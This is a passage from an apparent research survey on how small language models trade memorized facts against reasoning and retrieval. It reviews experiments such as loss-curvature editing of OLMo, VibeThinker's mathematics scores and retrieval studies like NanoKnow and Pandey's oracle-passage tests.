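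Research on human readers gives the idea some support. In *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?*, Hirsch (2000) disputed the view that pupils who learn general inquiry skills can pick up facts as they need them. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) had 64 pupils read about half an inning of baseball and retell it. Of the text's 197 ideas, poor readers who knew baseball well recalled 114 on average, while good readers who knew little about it recalled only 68. In *Some context on context*, Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020) object that this can't show that knowledge matters more than reading skill, because the study excluded the weakest readers and found no reliable difference between good and poor readers. They prefer an experiment by Bransford and Johnson, in which people understood a puzzling passage much better if they first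 saw a picture of the situation. In *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019) tested 3,534 high-school students and found that knowledge of ecology was strongly related to comprehension only above a threshold. Knowing words such as "ecosystem" and "habitat" was especially important for predicting that threshold, which fits the emphasis on concepts. But all these studies concern people, who learn from far less text than language models do, so they are weak evidence about what a model needs.

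### Facts whose relevance nobody suspects

A model will search for a fact only if it suspects the fact is relevant. The question about warfarin and fluconazole names both drugs, so the need for a search is obvious. But if the user mentioned warfarin some time ago and now asks how to treat a yeast infection, a model that doesn't know about the interaction may look up yeast infections, find fluconazole and recommend it.

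One reply is to search every time. *Evolve* (2026) describes a system that runs a search for every factual question, because its model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, would be unreliable at identifying which facts it has stored. The model then doesn't have to detect that a fact is missing, but it still has to choose what to search for, and a search for treatments won't necessarily return a warning about warfarin. The system also skips the search when it classifies a message as conversation or coding, so a casual remark about a grandmother's medicines might not trigger one.

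A general concept can be enough to prompt the right lookup. A model that has stored the fact that drugs can interact can check any new drug against the ones a patient already takes, without having stored each interaction. Storing which kinds of things tend to affect each other takes far fewer bits than storing every case. This approach fails when the connected things seem unrelated. A model that represents grapefruit juice only as a drink may never check it against a cholesterol drug. Such connections may be worth storing in the parameters even if they are rare, because a model is unlikely to search for them.

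### The price of a lookup

Each lookup adds delay, even when the model can identify what to look up. If each takes half a second, two lookups about warfarin delay the answer by one second, but reviewing all of a patient's medicines could take forty lookups, which would add 20 seconds if done one after another. Searching the web also removes two advantages of a local model, privacy and the ability to work offline.

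A database on the phone keeps both. At 1 bit per yes-or-no entry, the 12,000-entry list of enzymes takes 1.5 kilobytes and all 499,500 pairs take about 62 kilobytes, not counting the drug names. The database still needs updates, and it covers only the subjects its developers thought to include.

A lookup can also fail at any of four steps: noticing the gap, wording the query, judging the result and drawing the inference. If the steps are independent and the model succeeds at each 90 percent of the time, the whole lookup succeeds 66 percent of the time. At 60 percent per step, it succeeds 13 percent of the time. A missing concept can make every step less reliable, which is a good reason to store it. Facts that are dangerous to get wrong are also worth memorizing, because a model that reliably recalls a fact can skip these steps.

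When a lookup succeeds, the model may use the fact better than if it had memorized it. Karpathy compares the knowledge in a model's parameters to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and the text in its input to working memory. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests one reason for the difference. What a model learns in training may stay tied to the task or format in which it appeared, while the model may have learned to use text in its input more flexibly.

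Patel quantified the contrast for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. It has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each token of training text, but uses about 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its input, 35 million times as much. The ratio overstates the difference because it compares storage space rather than information. Identifying any one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary takes only about 17 bits.

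In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) found that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters mostly failed to extract an answer they didn't already know, even from a passage that contained it. If they failed because they didn't understand the terms in the passage, storing more concepts should help. If they ignored the passage or couldn't follow the instructions, they would need different training.

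## Whether reasoning survives the loss of facts

The case for storing concepts and looking up facts assumes that a model can lose most of its facts and still reason. Goedecke doubted this assumption, which the evidence only partly supports. Models that lose facts can still draw logical conclusions from statements in the question, and small models can solve very hard problems in mathematics and programming. But removing facts from a trained model damages its arithmetic, and few experiments have tested reasoning that depends on specialist knowledge.

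### Between reciting and reasoning

Researchers call it *memorization* when a model succeeds only on items from its training text, and *generalization* when it also succeeds on new items of the same kind. They can test for memorization by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A test for generalization could leave the sum 5 + 7 out of the training text and ask the model for it afterwards.

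Much of what a model does lies between memorization and reasoning. A model that reproduces a whole paragraph about the small-town museum is reciting. If it answers "1887" to a question in unfamiliar wording, it has memorized the year but not the sentence. To work out the centenary, it can apply a rule, although a model can also memorize common sums. Logical inference depends least on memory. If a question states that the museum is older than the station and the station is older than the school, a model can conclude that the museum is older than the school, even if it has never come across any of them.

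### Removing the parts that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed little-used parts of a trained model and tested which abilities it lost. They used OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public, so they could check what it had memorized.

The method relies on the fact that a model uses some parameters on much more text than others. Suppose that disturbing the parameters for grammar adds 1 bit to the penalty on every sentence, while disturbing those for the museum's founding year adds 9 bits on one sentence in a million. Averaged over all text, disturbing the grammar parameters adds about 100,000 times as much to the penalty, even though it adds less on the one sentence that needs the year.

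Since a single parameter can serve many purposes, Merullo and colleagues look for useful combinations of parameters. They work on weight matrices, grids of parameters that turn a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers:

1. They run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each matrix W, they record the inputs a and the gradients g, which measure how much the penalty would change if each output changed slightly.
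2. They average the products aaᵀ into a matrix A and the products ggᵀ into a matrix G. The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are patterns in the inputs, and the eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strongly each one occurs. The eigenvectors uᵢ of G are patterns in the outputs, and λᵢ measures how strongly the penalty responds to each one.
3. They rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern. A component's score is λᵢ × μⱼ, so it is high only if the input pattern is common and the output pattern matters.
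4. They keep the highest-scoring components until these make up 60 percent of the total score, and set the rest to zero.

The score approximates the *curvature* of the average penalty, which is how sharply the penalty rises when the component changes. Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of three neighbouring layers of the 32-layer model. They chose the layers by testing which edits best suppressed recitation.

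The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit. In the first row, an answer is correct if the model exactly reproduces the next 48 tokens of a memorized passage.

| Test | Ability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized web passages | Recitation | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| TriviaQA | Closed-book facts | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA | Closed-book facts | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA with an article | Open-book facts | 76.0 | 72.0 |
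| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | Open-book facts | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth) | Logic | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Putting three objects in order | Logic | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Putting seven objects in order | Logic | 32.8 | 30.4 |

The edited model lost nearly all of its ability to recite memorized text and roughly a fifth of the facts it could recall without a supplied text. It lost almost none of its ability to reason logically or answer questions from a text it was given. It became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with its average prediction loss rising by about 0.26 bits per token.

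It mostly lost less common facts. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues ranked these kinds of facts by an indirect measure of frequency, taken from an earlier OLMo model, but the pattern matches that of small models, which also mostly lack less common facts.

Some of the logic scores held up only because they were low to begin with. On a test of tracking objects as people swap them, the original model scored 35 percent with three objects and 15 percent with seven, about the same as guessing, so it had no skill to lose. The four logic tests in the table are better evidence because the original model scored well above chance on them. The gain on Boolean expressions is only 12 questions out of 250 and may be luck.

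Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a cleaner separation. They disabled the parts of Qwen2.5-7B, another 7-billion-parameter model, that were most active when it recalled facts. Recall fell by 15 percent and reasoning by 2 percent. When they disabled the parts most active during reasoning, recall fell by 3 percent and reasoning by 14 percent. But the test had only 30 questions of each kind, so the main effects amount to four or five answers. A model can also answer one of the reasoning questions from memory, since it asks which continent Paris is in after stating that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe.

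### Why arithmetic suffers too

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, which suggests that it did not remove facts alone and leave reasoning intact. In one word problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model set up the problem correctly, using the same steps as the original model word for word, but added the numbers incorrectly and gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

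The damage extends to other tasks that involve numbers. Accuracy fell from 62 to 40 percent at counting objects in a list, and from 71 to 62 percent at working out whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. On a harder exam, the mathematics score dropped by a third, while the computer science score stayed the same.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized many sums, storing "20 + 80 + 160" much as it stores a founding year. Or it may actually calculate, but with precise mechanisms that few texts require. Their measurements can't distinguish between these explanations, because the components would have low average curvature in either case.

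In either case, the method separates widely used components from rarely used ones, which is not the same as separating reasoning from facts, so a rare reasoning skill would be lost along with the rare facts. This is also a concern for models that are small from the start, since Huang and colleagues' small models failed to learn the rarer versions of modular addition.

Losing arithmetic is less serious in practice, because a model that knows which sums to do can use a calculator. In the sheep problem, the edited model still seems to have known which sums to do.

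### Tiny models that learn sums or capitals

The edited OLMo model had learned its facts before losing them. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) instead trained models of different capacities from scratch, from about 1,500 parameters to 10.6 million. All of them processed text one character at a time.

One training set contained 196 additions and subtractions of single digits. Barron and White left out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, and after training they asked each model for each missing answer ten times. A second training set contained 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y", which a model can only memorize. They also trained the models on both sets together. The parameter counts in the table are for the models trained on arithmetic, and those trained on capitals were slightly larger.

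| Parameters | Missing answers correct | Capitals correct | Additions correct, trained on both | Capitals correct, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8% | 31% | 2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Only the smallest model produced the missing arithmetic answers, and it was also the only one that couldn't memorize the capitals. Barron and White conclude that a model with too little room to memorize has to find the underlying rule, while a larger one memorizes because it has room. This resembles the suggestion by Morris and colleagues that generalization starts when a model runs out of space. When trained on both the arithmetic and the capitals, no model produced the missing answers, and the smallest became much worse at the arithmetic it had been trained on. This result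 would fit Karpathy's view that memorized knowledge gets in the way of thinking.

But the smallest model's rule was very limited. When Barron and White tested the model on numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and under 5 percent of the subtractions. They describe this as narrow extrapolation rather than real generalization.

Lack of capacity may not be the explanation either. Each answer is one of 19 possible numbers, so all 196 answers together contain at most about 830 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model could store about 2,900 bits, enough to memorize them all. That rate comes from models hundreds of times larger and may not hold at this size, since the model also failed to memorize 50 capitals. Still, its success at arithmetic doesn't show that it had run out of capacity.

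The experiment has other weaknesses. It had only four missing answers, and the largest model trained with a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others, although this can't explain why the two middle models failed. Barron and White did rule out some other causes. The pattern was the same when all models used identical safeguards against overfitting, and training the largest model for 1.5 million steps didn't help.

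The results are also weak evidence about models on phones, because the ratio of parameters to training text is so different. The 10.6-million-parameter model had about 54,000 parameters for each sum in its training data, and it saw each sum at least 15,000 times. A model such as LFM3-1.7B is trained on far more text than it could memorize. Larger models do find rules when the examples are more varied, as Huang and colleagues' models did with modular addition. The experiment therefore shows that repeating a small set of examples encourages memorization in a model with ample capacity, not that small models generally reason better.

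### Memorized answers that depend on reasoning

A model may not store facts and reasoning separately. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that memorized answers can depend on the same steps as reasoning. They trained small models on four-digit addition, with wrong answers for 5 percent of the 40,000 training sums. A model can only reproduce the wrong answers by memorizing them.

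The models first learned to add. By step 4,000 of training, they gave the correct answer to nearly all of the falsified sums, although they had seen only wrong answers to those sums. They began to memorize the wrong answers after step 5,000. By the end of training, they reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly.

Even then, the models kept computing the correct answers internally. Du and colleagues read out what a four-layer model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. For the falsified sums, the first digit of the answer was correct about half the time at the second-to-last stage but almost never at the last, where the memorized wrong digit replaced it. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained from scratch on the same sums showed a similar pattern.

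A second task tested whether the wrong answers depended on the correct steps. The models learned facts such as that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. They then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training set. To answer correctly, a model has to identify Drew first. When Du and colleagues erased the information about Drew from the model's internal numbers, the model became considerably less likely to give the memorized wrong answer, even though it could have linked the question directly to the wrong name without identifying Drew. The erasure affected correct answers to new questions even more.

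Reasoning depended much less on memorization than memorization did on reasoning. In the addition model, memorizing a wrong answer slightly altered the activity of existing neurons. For example, the model had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, but the model had learned to suppress it for this one sum. When Du and colleagues restored the neurons' activity from before memorization, the wrong answers mostly disappeared and the model added new numbers perfectly.

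This shows that a model can lose memorized items without losing the rule, which is encouraging for building small models that store fewer facts. But the same neurons are used for both, so crudely cutting facts out of a finished model can damage the rule too. Shared neurons may explain part of the damage to arithmetic in OLMo, although Merullo and colleagues did not test this.

It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary facts. A wrong sum is an exception to a rule the model already follows, so the model could plausibly store it as a small correction. But no rule gives the museum's founding year, so the model has no correct answer to adjust.

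Memorizing may also weaken a small model's reasoning. When 10 percent of the training answers were wrong, a four-layer model answered only 68 percent of new questions about mentors and crushes correctly, and Du and colleagues needed eight layers for good results. Part of the difficulty could be that memorizing and reasoning compete for space in the model, but wrong answers also make the rule harder to learn.

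### How knowledge and reasoning grow with size

Other experiments compare released models without modifying them. If reasoning needs fewer parameters than facts do, it should suffer less as models get smaller. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) compared 23 models of 135 million to 32 billion parameters on tests of language skill, comprehension of a supplied text and factual recall. Each tenfold increase in size added about 14 percentage points to factual recall but only 7 to language skill. Size explained 81 percent of the variation in recall and about half of the variation in language skill.

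On the reading tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 72 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter model from a different developer scored 70 percent. This shows that a small model can read well, but because the developers differ, it doesn't show that size is no help in reading.

The difference between 14 and 7 points is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the language tests offer two or three options, so guessing earns nearly half the marks and leaves less room for improvement. The scores also depend on how well a model handles the test format. Gemma 2 9B scored lower on language skill than a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which is very unlikely to reflect their command of English. Few of the tests require more than one step of reasoning.

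Competition mathematics is a much harder test of reasoning. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) described VibeThinker-1.5B, the predecessor of VibeThinker-3B. The table compares both models with much larger ones from DeepSeek on two student mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
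|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B before its reasoning training | 1.5 billion | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 74 | 50 | 47 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 671 billion | 70 | 42 | 72 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 91 | 89 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 93 | 90 | 82 |

Both small models match a DeepSeek model more than 200 times their size in mathematics but fall behind it on science questions. Li's line for obscure facts predicts scores of about 32 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 69 percent for one with 671 billion. Neither VibeThinker paper reports a plain test of factual recall that could check these predictions. If the predictions are roughly right, reasoning at this level doesn't require more facts than a 3-billion-parameter model can hold.

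The training explains some of this success. Xu and colleagues built VibeThinker-3B from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model. They trained it on several solutions to each problem, worked out by stronger models, and then rewarded it for correct answers, which a program checked. The model could write up to about 64,000 tokens per problem. A small model can make up for its size by taking more steps, if each step is simple enough and it can keep track of earlier steps in writing.

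In their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning compresses better than facts and concepts. Their reason is that solving checkable problems relies on a few procedures, such as searching, testing constraints and correcting errors, which a model can reuse across problems.

One of their results supports this. They had the model solve each problem 32 times, check five key claims in every solution and choose the answer with the most reliable support. This eliminated about 60 percent of its errors on AIME 2025 but only 9 percent of those on GPQA Diamond, as would be expected if the model lacked knowledge that checking couldn't supply. But it also eliminated only 18 percent of the errors on a set of harder mathematics problems, so the errors that remain after checking aren't always due to missing knowledge.

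The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain the gain from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The GPQA Diamond score rose by more than 23 points, while on Li's line, doubling a model's size adds only about 5 points of factual knowledge. Better training and a different starting model probably account for much of the gain, so the smaller model's low score can't have been entirely due to its size. VibeThinker-3B also didn't keep up on every reasoning test. It scored 39 percent on OJBench, a set of difficult programming problems, compared with 48 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 59 for Gemini 3 Pro.

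Reasoning takes far more parameters when a model has to do it silently with facts from its own memory. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* trained models on artificial networks of facts and had them infer missing links from several known ones, without training them to write out the steps. A model of the best size could reason reliably over at most about 0.008 bits of information per parameter, 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter that a model can store. The two figures measure information differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that storing facts takes much less capacity than combining them silently.

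A small model should therefore do better when the facts are in its input and it writes out its reasoning, which is another reason to use retrieval.

### What remains untested

The experiments cover some steps of the question about warfarin and fluconazole better than others. Once a search has returned the facts about the enzyme, combining them resembles the ordering and truth-telling puzzles, which the edited OLMo model solved about as well as it did before the edit. Calculating a reduced dose without a calculator is riskier.

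None of these experiments tested whether a model that has lost facts would still suspect an interaction and search for it. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the edited model's scores on other tests. Its score on a common-sense test fell only from 75 to 73 percent, so it probably kept most of its familiarity with everyday things. Its score fell from 34 to 30 percent on health exam questions and from 16 to 12 percent on chemistry questions, where guessing would score about 10 percent. The exam questions mix facts, concepts and calculation, so these scores can't show which of the three the model lost.

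High scores in mathematics contests are also weak evidence that a small model can reason well when a problem leaves out important information. A contest problem states everything except some standard mathematics, and a program can check the answer. A patient's question may leave out the most important detail, such as another medicine, and the model has to know enough to ask about it. Diagnosing a fault in a machine or judging whether a contract is unusual also depends on recognizing what is missing. A small model might still do these things well with concepts alone.

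Like VibeThinker-3B, OLMo was exposed to ordinary facts while it was learning to reason. Editing the trained model can't show whether it needed those facts to learn to reason, because the edit removes facts stored in the model but not what it learned from them.

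## What small models gain from retrieved text

When a small model lacks a fact, software can supply a passage that contains it, but the model still has to find the answer there. Experimental results differ on how often small models do this, partly because some of the passages contained the words of the answer without answering the question. The experiments also give indirect evidence about whether a model needs concepts to use retrieved text.

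### Models with a known training text

Most developers don't publish their training text, so an outsider can't tell whether a correct answer came from the retrieved passage or from memory. *NanoKnow* avoids this problem by testing models built with nanochat, Karpathy's open program for making small chatbots. These models were pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of about 97 million educational web pages.

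The questions came from two established tests, Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google) and SQuAD (questions about particular Wikipedia passages). For each question, a program searched FineWeb-Edu for the 100 best-fitting pages and checked them for the exact words of the answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then rejected coincidental matches, such as a page that mentions one of South Carolina's wins when the question asks who won the championship.

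About 66 percent of the Natural Questions and 71 percent of the SQuAD questions had a page that passed. A 1.9-billion-parameter model without a passage scored only about 1 percent on the rest, which suggests that the sorting worked.

The table covers the questions whose answers appear in the training text. Another language model graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage correct, averaged over two or three versions of each model size. The excerpts are about 200 words long and come from the training pages.

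| Parameters | Natural Questions, no passage | Natural Questions, training excerpt | SQuAD, no passage | SQuAD, training excerpt | SQuAD, original passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.9 billion | 22 | 48 | 17 | 55 | 74 |
| 2.2 billion | 28 | 52 | 22 | 58 | 77 |

The excerpt more than doubled the 1.9-billion-parameter models' accuracy on Natural Questions, even though it came from their own training text. The models had failed to store or recall much of the information in that text, and the excerpt supplied it.

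Retrieved text helped most with rare facts. Without a passage, the larger models did more than twice as well on answers found on over 50 pages as on those found on five or fewer. A passage reduced this difference, especially on SQuAD, but didn't remove it.

The smallest models tested in *NanoKnow* could barely answer questions from a passage. *NanoKnow* concludes that smaller models benefit more from a passage, because these models improved by the largest factor, but a rise from 1 to 2 percent is of no practical use.

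### Familiar subjects, remembered answers or easier questions

SQuAD's original passages contain the answer to every question. Given these passages, one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models produced exactly the expected words for 67 percent of the questions whose answers also appear in its training text, FineWeb-Edu, and 55 percent of the others. One possible reason is that a model can use a passage more accurately when its training has covered the concepts in it.

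Partial recall is another. When a language model judged the answers instead of a program looking for exact words, the gap shrank to about 74 percent against 69. Suppose the model reads both kinds of passage equally well and succeeds 69 percent of the time. Without a passage, it recalls about 17 percent of the answers it has seen. If it recalls the same share of the answers it misreads, its score rises to

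0.69 + 0.31 × 0.17 ≈ 0.74.

Recall alone could therefore account for the whole judged gap. The calculation assumes that a model is no better at reading passages about facts it recalls than passages about other facts, and that a passage doesn't interfere with recall.

The questions may also differ in difficulty. A question's answer counted as present in the training text only if its exact words appeared there. Names and dates often meet this condition, but long phrases seldom do, and a model is also less likely to reproduce them word for word. This could explain why the gap is more than twice as large when the model's answer must match the exact words.

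A better test of familiarity would use only questions whose answers don't appear in the training text, so that recall couldn't help. It would compare questions about subjects that FineWeb-Edu covers often with equally difficult questions about subjects it hardly mentions. The text is public, so anyone could count the mentions.

### Irrelevant passages

*NanoKnow* also measured the harm from irrelevant search results, using a random 200-word excerpt from each of several high-ranked pages that lacked the answer. When a 1.9-billion-parameter model received only one such excerpt, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 23 to 19 percent.

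Irrelevant text also made the right passage less useful. The model scored 49 percent with the right passage alone, 45 percent when one irrelevant excerpt stood between that passage and the question, and 38 percent when four did. It did best when the right passage came directly before the question and worst when it was in the middle of irrelevant ones. Still, 38 percent is well above the 23 percent the model scored from memory, so a search that returns one useful passage out of five can be worthwhile.

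Larger models generally resist distraction better. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found the clearest improvement between 4 and 8 billion. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did almost equally well.

Irrelevant text can even make a model abandon an answer it knows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which six language models disregarded their known answers in over 60 percent of cases when a passage was added, whether or not it was relevant. The net loss in *NanoKnow* is much smaller, but a net loss hides any known answers that a model loses while it gains others.

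### An oracle passage that may not answer the question

Pandey tried to remove search errors by giving each model an oracle passage, one chosen because it contains the answer. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts. Each model first answered without a passage, and the questions it answered exactly right were counted as known. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these were 18.5 percent of the questions.

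The table shows the percentage of answers that three Qwen2.5 models got right once they had passages.

| Questions and passages | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, with search results | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Unknown, with an oracle passage | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Known, with search results | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Known, with an oracle passage | 43 | 54 | 58 |

When given an oracle passage, which contains the answer, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 15 percent of the questions it couldn't answer without retrieval, and it missed 42 percent of those it could. Overall, oracle passages raised its accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while search results lowered it by 3. A 360-million-parameter model answered no questions correctly with either. Pandey concludes that models this small mostly can't use retrieved text.

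However, many of the oracle passages may not have answered the questions. A passage qualified if it contained the words of the answer, and 756 of the 1,000 questions had a match in a collection of 500,000 passages, about 2 percent of English Wikipedia. If only one Wikipedia article answered each question, about 20 questions should have had a match. If k articles answered each question, the expected share of questions with a match would be 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which reaches 75.6 percent only when k is about 70.

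Few facts appear in 70 articles, but common names, places and years appear in thousands. For example, one question asks which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. A passage about a Danish footballer would qualify as an oracle passage if it contained the word "Denmark", but it wouldn't help a model that didn't already know the answer.

The search results support this suspicion. For 76 percent of the questions, the collection held a passage containing the answer's words, but the best search method ranked such a passage in its top 20 for only about 34 percent. The search may have missed some good passages, but many of the matching passages it ranked low were probably about something else.

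For the 7-billion-parameter model, 61 percent of the errors were responses that had little to do with the passage, and another 24 percent were refusals. Pandey treats both as failures to use the text, but a model handles an irrelevant passage, such as one about a footballer, correctly when it ignores the passage or replies that the passage doesn't answer the question.

### Checks on the result

To check passage quality, Pandey removed the lowest-scoring 15 percent of oracle passages, which changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. If all of those passages had been useless, removing them should have raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unknown questions from 14.6 to about 17 percent. Either the removed passages were about as useful as the rest or the passage scores were bad at identifying useless ones, so most of the passages could still have been irrelevant.

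Quantization is unlikely to explain much. The Qwen models stored each parameter in 4 bits, and Wang and colleagues found only mild losses in memory for facts at that precision. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 16 bits also did worse with search results than without them, scoring about 17 percent instead of 24. But it wasn't tested with oracle passages, so its result can't confirm the main finding.

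Exact-match scoring also lowered the results, because a correct answer inside a longer sentence counted as wrong. Accepting such answers raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unknown questions from 14.6 to about 21 percent.

The loss of known answers is also hard to interpret. Pandey counted an answer as known if the model got it right once, and a model may miss some of these questions whenever the prompt changes, even without a passage. Adding a neutral passage of the same length to every question would have helped to separate the effect of changing the prompt from distraction.

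Pandey instructed the models to base their answers on the passages, which could also have made them ignore what they had learned in training. But when Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped, its overall score hardly changed.

Irrelevant passages may not be the only reason retrieved text can lower accuracy. In a preliminary test, the search found passages containing the answer's words for 70 questions. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 37 percent of these correctly without the passages and 27 percent with them. The difference is only seven questions, and some of the passages may still have been irrelevant, but the result suggests that added text can do harm even when it contains the answer.

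### Small models can usually read a relevant passage

The same Qwen models do far better when the passage clearly answers the question. *OKBench* (2025), an automatically generated benchmark, gave models the passage containing each answer.

| Model | Parameters | Correct without a passage | Correct with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 5 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 3 | 75 |
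| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 7 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 9 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 17 | 90 |

The models already knew too few of the answers to explain these gains. Even if the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept every correct answer it had given without a passage, it must have used the text to answer about 86 percent of the questions it had missed. Pandey's questions may be harder, especially those that combine several facts, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the 7-billion-parameter model's drop from about 88 percent to 15 percent.

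Irrelevant passages probably explain most of the difference between the two studies. If the 7-billion-parameter model can answer correctly from nine out of ten relevant passages, its score of 15 to 21 percent on Pandey's unknown questions would mean that roughly a fifth of the oracle passages were relevant. Someone would have to read a sample of them to check. *NanoKnow* used a language model to remove coincidental matches, so its evidence on how well models read passages is more reliable.

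How well a small model uses retrieved text depends less on its size than on its training. The smallest nanochat models scored 6 percent when given SQuAD's original passages, while the 1-billion-parameter models in *OKBench* scored 70 percent or more on their test. The tests differ, but doubling the number of parameters is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that models with under a billion parameters can keep track of people and things through a story, which is one of the skills involved in reading.

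Small models have more trouble than large ones combining facts, even when the source text is supplied. *ListQA* (2026) asks models to produce structured lists of facts. Supplying the source page helped every model far more than longer reasoning did, and the strongest models then did almost as well on complex lists as on simple ones. The gap between simple and complex lists was larger for smaller models.

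A well-designed store of facts can make up for a large difference in model size. OpenBallast, a project that publishes files of facts that small models can look up, tested Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The models scored 61, 66 and 68 percent from memory, and 87 to 91 percent with the same facts to look up. The 2-billion-parameter model with a 470-megabyte file beat the 12-billion-parameter model without one. But looking facts up made the models more likely to invent answers to questions that had no answer.

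### How the gain changes with size, training and storage

The experiments so far compare finished models that developers trained in different ways. For *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They also built searchable stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same kind of text. For each question, a search program supplied five passages.

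They then fitted a formula for the loss L on the right answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. Let n be the model's parameters, d its training tokens and r the tokens in the store, all in billions. The formula is

L = A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−β) + L₀ − C·n^(−δ)·(d / 10n)^(−ζ)·ln(1 + η·r).

The first three terms describe the loss of a model without retrieval. A·n^(−α) falls as the model gets larger, B·d^(−β) falls with more training text, and L₀ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. On Natural Questions, α is about 0.39, so making the model ten times larger reduces A·n^(−α) by about 60 percent.

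The last term is the reduction in loss from retrieval. C sets its overall size, and the factor n^(−δ) makes it depend on the number of parameters. On Natural Questions, δ is about 0.60, so a model with a tenth as many parameters gains about four times as much from the same store, if both models have the same number of training tokens per parameter.

The gain depends on how much text the model was trained on relative to its size, through the factor (d / 10n)^(−ζ). With ζ at about 0.26, a model trained on a tenth as many tokens per parameter gains about 1.8 times as much. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine tests, and on those seven, retrieval lowered the loss most for small and lightly trained models.

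The logarithm makes each addition to the store less valuable than the last. The parameter η controls how quickly this happens, but on every test it reached one million, the highest value the researchers allowed, so the data can't show how small a store could be and still help.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the logarithm is about 13.8 with a 1-billion-token store and 16.8 with a 20-billion-token store. The formula therefore predicts that the smaller store gives 82 percent of the larger one's benefit. In the measurements, a store with one token per parameter gave a median of 91 percent of the largest gain.

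This is encouraging for phones, since one token per parameter for LFM3-1.7B would be 1.7 billion tokens, or about 7 GB of plain text. But the result is about average gains on standard tests, so it doesn't mean that a store this size contains most of the facts people look up. Search can't find the small-town museum's founding year if it isn't in the store. Retrieved passages were often on the right topic but lacked the specific name or date, so better search might also make larger stores more useful.

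The search software is another obstacle. Singh and colleagues made text searchable with an 8-billion-parameter model, which is more than twice the size of the largest model they trained to answer questions. A phone would need a much smaller search model, and they didn't test whether they would get the same gains with one.

### Looking up text the model has already seen

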